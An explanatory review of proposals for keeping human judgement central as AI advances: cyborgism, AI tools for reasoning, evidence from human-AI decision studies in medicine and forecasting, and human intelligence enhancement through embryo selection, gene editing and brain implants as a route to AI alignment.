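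"Cyborgism" acknowledges that it would be tempting to stop having a person steer the model, and compares this to designing a missile. An engineer can improve the missile's shape and the way soldiers aim it, but can't predict the wind, so past a certain point the way to hit the target more often is to add a computer that corrects the course. Similarly, a record of a researcher's choices in Loom could train a model to make those choices itself, which would save a lot of time. The paper also admits that much of the evidence for its method is anecdotal. Developers have since built models that carry out long tasks unsupervised, and anyone who works as a "cyborg" now competes with them.

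### Help for whole societies

Cyborgism would equip a small number of researchers. Supporters of "AI for human reasoning" want to help everyone else too. They start with people's weaknesses instead of with what AI can do, and ask what software would help with each one. For example, a government may overlook a way its plan could fail, or a newspaper may repeat a figure without knowing its source. Supporters see their approach as a middle way between teaching people to reason better one at a time and biological enhancement, which they expect to come too late.

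The physician Sean Koon makes a similar proposal in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence* (2025). He wants tools to be "preconclusive," meaning they offer relevant information and ways of thinking about it, but no solution. Such an investment tool might show a company's effects on the environment and human rights next to its financial returns. The designer still chooses which effects to show, so the software reflects some of the designer's values, but the investor can see those effects and disregard them.

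*The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses how AI could affect a whole society's ability to work out what is true. Forethought hopes for tools that flag misleading language, or that give everyone forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. Another of its designs, in *AI tools for collective epistemics*, would let anyone who sees a claim check where it came from and how robust it is. But even if nobody intends harm, AI could also speed up events until nobody can follow them, fill hard-to-check subjects with plausible errors, and do so much of people's thinking that they lose the ability to do it themselves. Governments and companies might also deliberately use AI for propaganda and surveillance.

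Forethought argues that small initial differences in people's information and tools could grow very large. People with good information and tools can recognise which new tools are worth having, so their reasoning improves further. Forethought's example is the Scientific Revolution. People with bad information and tools find it harder to see what is wrong with them, and here Forethought's example is cults that cut members off from doubting relatives. In the past, deceiving a whole society took a great deal of human labour, and societies had time to adapt to new methods of deception. AI could do that labour cheaply, and faster than people adapt.

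The examples show that both processes exist, but not how strong either would be with AI, and Forethought gives no estimate. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence on persuasion by AI, on people letting AI think for them, and on feedback between people and AI systems. It concludes that AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but this won't happen by default.

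In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects that as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong decision-making tools quickly. Which tools people choose would then matter more, and people who reason badly are the least likely to choose good ones.

### A recommendation, or comments on your own plan

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of helping someone with the same decision. The 21 participants chose among 31 investment funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years. Each participant built a portfolio alone, then revised it twice, once with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

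The first assistant, RecommendAI, listed funds to add or drop when the participant pressed a button. With the second, ExtendAI, the participant wrote a plan with reasons in a text box, and the assistant returned the same text with comments inserted in bold, mostly about risk and how widely the plan spread the money. For example, one participant was considering two biotechnology funds and planned to buy only one. ExtendAI commented that the two had different focuses, so it might be worth holding both.

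| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the participant does first | Presses a button | Writes a plan with reasons |
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average increase in the number of countries in the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 | 10 |

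Half of the people who had felt confident with RecommendAI's help were apparently not satisfied with the outcome. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that they relied on it too much, and one participant said he followed the recommendations "without thinking too much about it." With ExtendAI, some participants found the comments too general to act on. Others had put so much work into their plan that they were no longer open to changing it, and one admitted to looking "for sentences confirming my strategy."

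With so few participants, the study is weak evidence that ExtendAI produces better portfolios. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the difference of 0.7 countries is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of about 6 with ExtendAI and 4 with RecommendAI). The study is better evidence that the two designs make people work differently. With ExtendAI, 77 per cent of the trades were already in the participant's plan before the assistant commented, while 45 per cent of the trades with RecommendAI came directly from the assistant. But all the participants were investing for someone else, based on a profile the researchers had written, so we can't tell whether either design would help people act on their own values.

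### Whether the help works

The best evidence that AI can help people decide comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard procedure or to one with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In both groups, 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

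The researchers counted a cancer as missed if it came to light before the next screening round or within two years. There were 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded.

It isn't clear how much good the extra detections did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), José Daniel Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With AI, screening therefore caught 6.4 of 7.95 cancers, which is the 80.5 per cent. It found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared more than two years later, and some might never have done harm.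 The researchers did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. The radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, which is a large benefit. That reduction came from letting the software decide which images got a second reader, so even in this successful case people gave up one of the decisions.

Help was much less useful when doctors had to diagnose a patient from a written case. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4 even though it scored 92 per cent on its own.

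Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily a person can check the help. A radiologist can look at the marked part of an image and see whether there is a lump, but a doctor checking a fluent argument that a patient has a rare disease has to do much of the reasoning needed to make the diagnosis. No one has tested this explanation, but it fits both results. A wider analysis of clinicians working with language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that the two together did not always do better than the AI alone.

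### Better than before, worse than the machine

Researchers can combine results from very different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. In 2024 the standard synthesis was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled over 300 such differences from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, with a g of −0.23. Together they did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The overall result was already less certain for newer systems, because the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

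Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have now repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. *AutoAnalysis* draws on 1,955 differences from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.35.

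Both findings can be true at once. If a person scores 60 on a test, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 70, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

The second finding rests on only 171 of the 1,955 differences, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is a good guide to a particular job. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the experiments lag behind the newest models.

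The second finding is more worrying for human control. An organisation that cares only about the score has a reason to remove the person as soon as the AI outperforms them. We can't tell from these experiments whether it should, because they measured tasks whose results could be scored. Nobody can score a city's decision about whether to spend more on wheelchair access to its stations in the same way.

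### What a person can add to a good forecast

A forecast makes it easier to separate what people know from what they want. Suppose an AI predicts as well as a professional forecaster, and a town asks it about a flood barrier that would cost £10 million. It estimates a 5 per cent chance that, without the barrier, a flood will do £100 million of damage and kill twenty people. The expected damage is £5 million, so the barrier isn't worth building for the money alone. But it would also save one life on average, at a net cost of £5 million. A better forecaster could make the 5 per cent estimate more accurate, but the town would still have to decide whether to pay. Someone also had to choose to ask about damage and deaths rather than how a concrete wall would change the riverside.

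People may be able to improve the forecast too, even if the AI is better at it. Statisticians measure the size of a forecaster's errors by their variance. Let the AI's errors have a variance of 1 and the person's a variance of 4, and suppose that the two make their mistakes independently. A plain average of their forecasts has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. But if the AI's forecast counts for 80 per cent and the person's for 20 per cent, the variance is

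0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

which is better than either of them. So a person with much larger errors can still be worth listening to, provided that the mistakes are different ones and that the person's view gets the right weight.

Gains like this are well documented where researchers combine independent judgements by formula, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. People who see the AI's answer first and then adjust it are in a worse position, because their view is no longer independent and they have to guess how much weight to give the AI's answer and their own. They could learn how to weight them if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right.

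Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and found that a typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without ever learning the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people did learn them. When the AI explained its advice and people learned the correct answers, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3). When the AI explained its advice but people did not learn the answers, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

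This result is hopeful. It suggests that human-AI pairs have done poorly partly because of how researchers tested them. But the favourable figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experimenters randomly chose which people got feedback, so the better results may have some other cause.

### When people stop checking

A person's judgement adds something only if it is independent of the machine's. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent when it was correct. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

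The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The size of the effect in a hospital is therefore unknown. The effect may also not be specific to AI. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert.

People can also miss something because a tool fails to flag it. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Again the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many errors. But a reader who expects the tool to mark every tumour has a reason to look less carefully at unmarked areas.

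The more lasting worry is that people who rely on AI will become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors find them. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they didn't.

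Budzyń and colleagues then compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. This drop of about a fifth is unlikely to be due to chance.

The decline could still have causes other than loss of skill. Nobody assigned the patients at random, so those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have taken less care over these examinations without having lost any ability. Sánchez found no other study in medicine that tested directly for loss of skill, and the Polish study can't show whether the decline lasts. Even so, a hospital that measures its doctors only while the software is running would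 never notice such a change.

If the decline is real, it weakens the case for decision support, because that case relies on people being able to overrule the tool. They need their own skill to know when to do so.

### Fields where the results come slowly

Breast screening and colonoscopy suit decision support because the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, thinks AI will help much less with questions whose answers can't be checked this way. He expects it to be "differentially bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy," partly because training needs either enormous amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback. A coding model can run its program to see whether it works, but a model gets no such feedback when it answers ethical questions or advises a government on how to avoid a war thirty years from now.

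He fears that if AI speeds up technology a great deal and wisdom hardly at all, people will face new decisions faster than they learn how to make them. AI might even slow philosophy down if it becomes better at producing plausible arguments than at making philosophical progress.

AI could at least set out the arguments and leave the conclusion to people, much as Koon's tools would. Wei Dai grants that this could help, but points out how quickly the arguments multiply. If every argument has three serious replies, and every reply has three more, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. Someone has to decide which to pursue, and that takes the same good judgement that was already in short supply. Philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. Many people would have urgent decisions to make and more material than they could read, and would be tempted to let the AI draw the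 conclusion.

Another reply comes from Wei Dai himself. Scientists often have to wait for experiments, and a five-year drug trial takes five years however clever the AI is. Philosophers and strategists mostly don't, so AI might speed up their work more than it speeds up science. He presents this as a possibility and says he isn't sure what follows from it. But scientists also rely on experiments to find their mistakes. An AI could produce a century's worth of moral philosophy in a week without giving people any better way to tell whether it was good.

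One of the people he was debating took a third position, arguing that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already reasons better about philosophy than the politicians and business leaders who will make the big decisions, so it would be best to hand the philosophy over to it. This may be right about the politicians, but handing the philosophy over means abandoning the idea that the values stay in the person. Wei Dai replied that different AIs could give different people very different answers.

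Slow feedback also affects the people who use the tools. The results of Berger and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust an AI by seeing how its advice turned out. A radiologist might learn this in a few months if someone reports the outcome of each case. A council that takes an AI's advice on a transit system may wait ten years for the outcome, and will then have only one case to learn from.

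Wei Dai thinks strategic advice from AI could help a lot if there is no way to pause AI development. He thinks a person with a billion dollars to spend might begin by asking a strategically competent AI what questions to ask it, but he wonders how anyone would check the answers. A commenter who asked him for this second-best plan described his first choice as a pause combined with making humans more intelligent.

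## Making human brains more capable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also hope for a pause on AI combined with smarter humans, the plan that a commenter attributed to Wei Dai. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they write that alignment looks to them too hard for the people now working on it, but not unsolvable.

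Yudkowsky and Soares think a researcher's conviction that they have solved alignment is poor evidence that they have, because people are not yet able enough to tell a real solution from a false one. They compare the situation to alchemy. Someone who knows enough nuclear physics to turn lead into gold is in a very different state of knowledge from someone who only feels enlightened about it. In principle each could notice which state they were in, but the alchemists reliably failed to. This did little damage because they could try again after a failed experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to get another try if people fail to align a superintelligence.

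Yudkowsky and Soares take some hope from Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, long before anyone could compare a clock in orbit with one on the ground. In their view, people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that these people would keep ordinary human motives, which the two don't expect an AI to have.

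The obvious alternative to enhancing humans is to let AI solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to do what the best researchers can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposal. Smarter people could at least check it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that if alignment proved too hard even for them, they might still design better treaties, or advance medicine so fast that there would be less reason to rush AI.

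This argument assumes that greater ability brings greater self-knowledge, which is doubtful. Isaac Newton was about as able as any scientist in history, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Better experiments did more than better brains to correct the alchemists. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they want people abler than Newton, but nobody has met such a person, so there is no direct evidence about how easily they would fool themselves.

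### The reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, makes a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, his name for cognitive enhancement, and X-risk is the risk that humanity dies out, here because of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks that making many people less smart would not reduce that risk, and that the current level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding it. He concludes that making people smarter would probably reduce the risk, though he says this is "not actually a proof of course."

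The argument applies the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed as a check on bias towards the status quo. Under this test, anyone who objects to raising some quantity should be able to explain why lowering it would be good, or why the present amount is just right.

In this case somebody could answer the first question differently. Benson-Tilsen assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first. A less able humanity would presumably build AGI later, or never, which on his own assumptions might be safer. The test also shows at most which direction to move in. It can't show that the very large step he wants is safe.

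Another of his reasons is that doing good generally takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Someone who wants to build any AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while someone who wants a safe one may get a single attempt and has to think it through beforehand. Extra brainpower should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones. He also expects AI developers to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who are obviously smarter and better informed than they are.

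In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects every reason he could think of why enhancement might make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some "give me some real pause." He assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, so he can't rely on only well-meaning people getting it.

His main worry is that smarter people would speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on alignment. Capabilities researchers have systems to experiment on, can see what works, and can divide the work among many teams. Alignment researchers can't yet study the AGI that worries them, and each has to understand the known obstacles before they can look in the right place. Regulation would speed up least, since it depends on explaining the danger to policymakers, most of whom are already adults and would not benefit from enhancement.

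Speeding up alignment and AGI research equally wouldn't help either. If alignment is forty years away and AGI is twenty, doubling the speed of both brings them to twenty and ten. AGI still comes first, and humanity has ten fewer years before it arrives.

Benson-Tilsen also answers his own reversal test. Societies have adapted to people as they are, and whatever ability they have to regulate dangerous technology may depend on that adaptation. A rapid change in human intelligence could disrupt that adaptation, in which case the present level may be the best one.

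One commenter on the second part pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145, and that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Perhaps humanity lacks good strategic judgement, and this has little to do with intelligence. The commenter's view of enhancement depended mainly on how good people's strategic judgement would be afterwards. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was a good question and that he was still thinking it through. His best answer elsewhere is that if many people are much more intelligent, some of them will also happen to be wise. But enhancement would also produce many brilliant people who are not especially wise, and AI companies would try to hire them with high salaries.

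### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell one form of enhancement. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to transfer to the womb. A company can test the embryos' DNA and calculate a polygenic score for each. The score predicts a trait such as height or IQ by adding up the tiny effects of a very large number of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without changing any of its genes.

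The expected gain in IQ, compared with an average embryo from the same couple, is roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × E(n)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. R² is the share of the variation in IQ among unrelated people that the polygenic score predicts. The formula halves R² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among siblings, such as a couple's embryos. The other half is between families. E(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations.

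Polygenic scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*. If we round this to 10 per cent and halve it, because siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people, the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (√0.05 × 15). The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would raise predicted IQ by about 5 points.

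| Number of embryos | E(n) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 |

A hundred times as many embryos would only about double the gain, and most couples have fewer than ten. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* takes five as typical for one round of IVF, with fewer for older mothers, and notes that not every healthy-looking embryo leads to a birth. If the best of ten embryos fails and the couple transfer the second-best, the expected gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.4.

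The scores also predict less well among siblings than the formula assumes. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, reports that about half of what they predict for cognitive and educational traits comes from differences between families, such as social and economic advantages. A couple's embryos would all share those advantages, so this part of the prediction can't help choose between them. The gain from ten embryos is 3.6 points if this halves the variance the score predicts among siblings, or 2.6 if it halves the correlation.

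The gain also depends on ancestry. Researchers have built the scores mostly from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and the scores are considerably less accurate for everyone else. If the correlation were 60 per cent as strong for a couple, they would get 60 per cent of the gain, or about 3 points.

Published estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection differ mainly in how accurate a polygenic score they assume. The Carmi Lab's *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) put the average gain at about 2.5 points with the scores of the time. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, estimated about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score of 2016, and at most 9 with an ideal score based on common variants. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical geneticist simulated 100,000 families and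 got at most about 6 points from ten embryos. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

The most recent figures come from Nucleus Genomics, an American company that began selling embryo comparisons in June 2025 and introduced new models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains that the company's headline figure, 14.3 IQ points, is the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one gains half of that, about 7.2 points.

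| Estimate | Embryos | Variance predicted | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmi Lab, 2019 scores | 5 | About 4% (implied by the formula) | 2.5 |
| Gwern, best score of 2016 | 10 | About 3% (implied by the formula) | 3 |
| The Infinitesimal, best possible score | 10 | 14% | 6 |
| Nucleus, as reported by Radar Digital | 10 | 19% | 7.2 |
| Gwern, upper bound | 10 | 33% | 9 |

The formula gives 7.1 for Nucleus and 6.1 for The Infinitesimal, so they disagree about the quality of the score, not the arithmetic. Nucleus reports a better score than The Infinitesimal considers possible. Part of the gap may come from how each side treats random error in short intelligence tests, since correcting for it raises the share of variance that a score appears to predict. Nucleus calculated its figures from about 40,000 adult siblings in a British database. Nobody has settled the matter by testing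 children born after such selection, because they are still babies.

A gain of 5 IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but it would matter more across a whole population. If every child's expected IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the number above 145 would rise from about 13 to about 38 in every 10,000. This is the best case for using simple embryo selection to get more exceptional researchers, and it would require nearly all parents to use IVF.

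### Repeating the selection in cell culture

Benson-Tilsen wants much more than 5 points. In his overview of enhancement methods, he sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. With eight billion people alive, there is only about a one per cent chance that even one is that able. The overview opens with a table comparing the methods, but he labels its numbers as made up, so they are not suitable to cite as estimates.

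One way to get further is to select many times before anyone has a baby. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected significant but probably not drastic effects from choosing among embryos once. They thought that eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make very large changes possible. The procedure, known as iterated embryo selection, would work like this:

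1. A laboratory makes embryos, tests their DNA and picks those with the highest scores.
2. It takes stem cells from the chosen embryos and turns them into eggs and sperm.
3. It combines these to make new embryos, tests them and picks again.
4. After enough rounds, a woman carries one of the final embryos to term.

If each round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50. The real gain per round would shrink as the embryos became more alike, unless the laboratory started with many unrelated donors. But a generation would take months at most instead of twenty or thirty years.

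Benson-Tilsen prefers a variant that selects among cells after meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, without making an embryo each time. He calculates that for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, it could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations. IQ would rise by about a third as much, because a score that predicts a ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of √(1/9), or 1/3, with it. A gain of ten standard deviations in the score would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

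This calculation extends a relationship measured among ordinary people far beyond anyone who has ever lived. The effects of the variants may not keep adding up that far. Even if they do, 3.3 standard deviations is less than half of seven, so the parents would have to be exceptional or the scores would have to improve a great deal.

A cell that has spent months in a dish may also have the wrong chemical marks on its DNA. These marks help determine which genes are active, and biologists don't fully understand which ones a fertilised egg needs to develop healthily or how to restore them. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck, but he still thinks the method is fairly close to feasible. This is partly because the same technology would let parents reduce their children's risk of disease, which gives many more people a reason to pay for it.

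### Editing genes in embryos and adults

Gene editing changes DNA directly. The usual tool is CRISPR, an enzyme that scientists can direct to cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell then changes the DNA as it repairs the cut. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

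His experiment targeted a single gene, while intelligence depends on thousands of variants that each have a very small effect. If a typical variant were worth a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits, and each could damage the DNA elsewhere. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the difference, because changing a harmless marker near one of them would do nothing. Selection can rely on such a marker because siblings usually inherit it together with the variant that matters.

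One proposed solution is to edit stem cells in several rounds, discard the damaged ones after each round, and make an embryo from the best that remain. This would avoid many of the risks of editing an embryo directly, but it has the same problem with chemical marks as repeated selection.

Editing adults' genes would be more attractive for alignment, since nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. But researchers would have to get the editing enzyme past the blood-brain barrier and into a large share of the brain's billions of cells. Another problem is that many of the relevant genes act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. Benson-Tilsen puts an optimistic ceiling on the gains from editing adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He doesn't know of a method for adults that there is strong reason to expect to work soon.

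He is even less hopeful about drugs, brain training and magnetic stimulation, most of which he dismisses as "weaksauce." His reason is roughly that if a simple change made brains better without any drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. This argument doesn't rule out changes that evolution couldn't make, or changes with drawbacks that people can now tolerate, such as needing more food.

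### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from neurons through electrodes, and some can also send signals back. People with paralysis have used implanted interfaces to move a cursor on a screen by thinking about moving their hand.

A brain implant could give people faster access to a computer. Someone could send a question to a language model by thought and receive the answer the same way. If they used to spend ten seconds typing, two minutes reading and an hour thinking about the reply, the implant saves at most two minutes and ten seconds. The answer still comes from the model, so this is faster decision support, even though the device is in the brain.

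A brain interface could instead change how the brain itself works. Benson-Tilsen's main idea is to connect distant parts of one brain. About half of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's brain. These fibres take a lot of energy to maintain, so fast communication between regions is probably important for thinking. Metal wires or optical cables could carry the same signals faster and in less space. An implant might then let neurons that were never directly connected work together, and the neurons would still do the thinking. Anyone who hopes to keep humans in control by merging them with AI needs to say which of these two kinds of interface they mean.

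The second kind is a long way off. When Benson-Tilsen wrote his overview in 2024, implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guessed that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Getting there would require at least two tenfold increases, and he thinks each may take several years of research. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded from, which might be acceptable for a paralyzed patient but not for a healthy person with a million electrodes.

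Connecting two people's brains might need a hundred times fewer connections, so he expects it to be feasible sooner. It would let them communicate faster than they can by talking. He isn't sure it would make either of them better at philosophy.

The other route would be to have a computer do some processing and pass the result back to the brain, but programmers don't know what processing would be useful to neurons. Linking neurons to other neurons avoids this problem, because the neurons may be able to organise themselves.

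### What companies sell and what rules allow

The market for embryo selection has grown faster than the evidence for it. Companies that tested embryos for disease risk used to refuse to predict traits such as IQ, although their technology could easily do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts that Nucleus began to offer such predictions in 2025, and that a competitor, Herasight, soon followed with a predictor that supposedly lets parents select for a gain of six to nine IQ points.

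On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) still described Nucleus as offering predictions of intelligence, along with tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

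The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic embryo screening at all, because there is too little evidence that it works and is safe. It also considers selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The society cannot forbid the service, and embryo screening is legal in the United States. But since 2015, Congress has used its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British law forbids clinics to implant edited embryos and lets them test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

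*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) asks governments to consider banning the practice, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that appear in adulthood. Ishii worries that parents will have false expectations, that they will treat children as products, and that people without the favoured traits will face stigma. A child may also turn out differently than expected because of upbringing, other genes or their own choices. Their choices are a particular problem for the alignment plan, because someone selected for intelligence may prefer other work, and nobody would have the right to make them work on AI safety.

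Benson-Tilsen admits that a baby can't consent. He replies that parents could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. That would make the choice kinder, but the child still wouldn't have consented, just as no child consents to any decision its parents make before its birth. Choosing for several traits at once also reduces the gain in each. With two unrelated traits of equal weight, the 5.2-point gain from choosing among ten embryos falls to 3.6.

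Selecting for one trait can also change others. The Carmi Lab warned that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with the risk of anorexia and autism. The risks of an occasional 5-point gain may be small, but a programme that raised the score by ten standard deviations would also cause large shifts in whatever is correlated with it.

Inequality is another concern. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) worries that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) objects that the companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. Benson-Tilsen agrees that everyone should have access once the expensive early stages are over. That would remove much of the unfairness but not the pressure, which grows when everyone else's children have the advantage.

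Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement raises ethical problems, but they weigh these against the possibility that superintelligence kills everyone. This argument supports enhancement only if enhancement would reduce that danger, which depends on whether it could arrive in time.

### Twenty years to grow up

A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) estimates that an enhanced person wouldn't become an active researcher until 20 to 25 years after birth. A child born in 2026 from an embryo chosen in 2025 would turn twenty in 2046.

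The stronger methods still have to be developed. Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could have strong genetic enhancement ready in five or ten years, so the first people to benefit would begin work 25 to 35 years from now. Another commenter thought 50 years more likely, because cautious regulators would want to see one slightly modified generation reach adulthood before allowing larger changes in the next.

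In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen responds to the objection that reprogenetics, his word for choosing or changing the genes of future children, would take too long. He concedes that it would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrived within fifteen years. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and he thinks even a small chance that it is far off makes the work worthwhile.

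He imagines that enhancement would save the world in 50 years, and that extra effort now could shorten this to 40. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is 12.9 per cent after 40 years and 7.7 per cent after 50. The extra effort would therefore improve humanity's chances by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the improvement is about 1 point, which he still considers very valuable.

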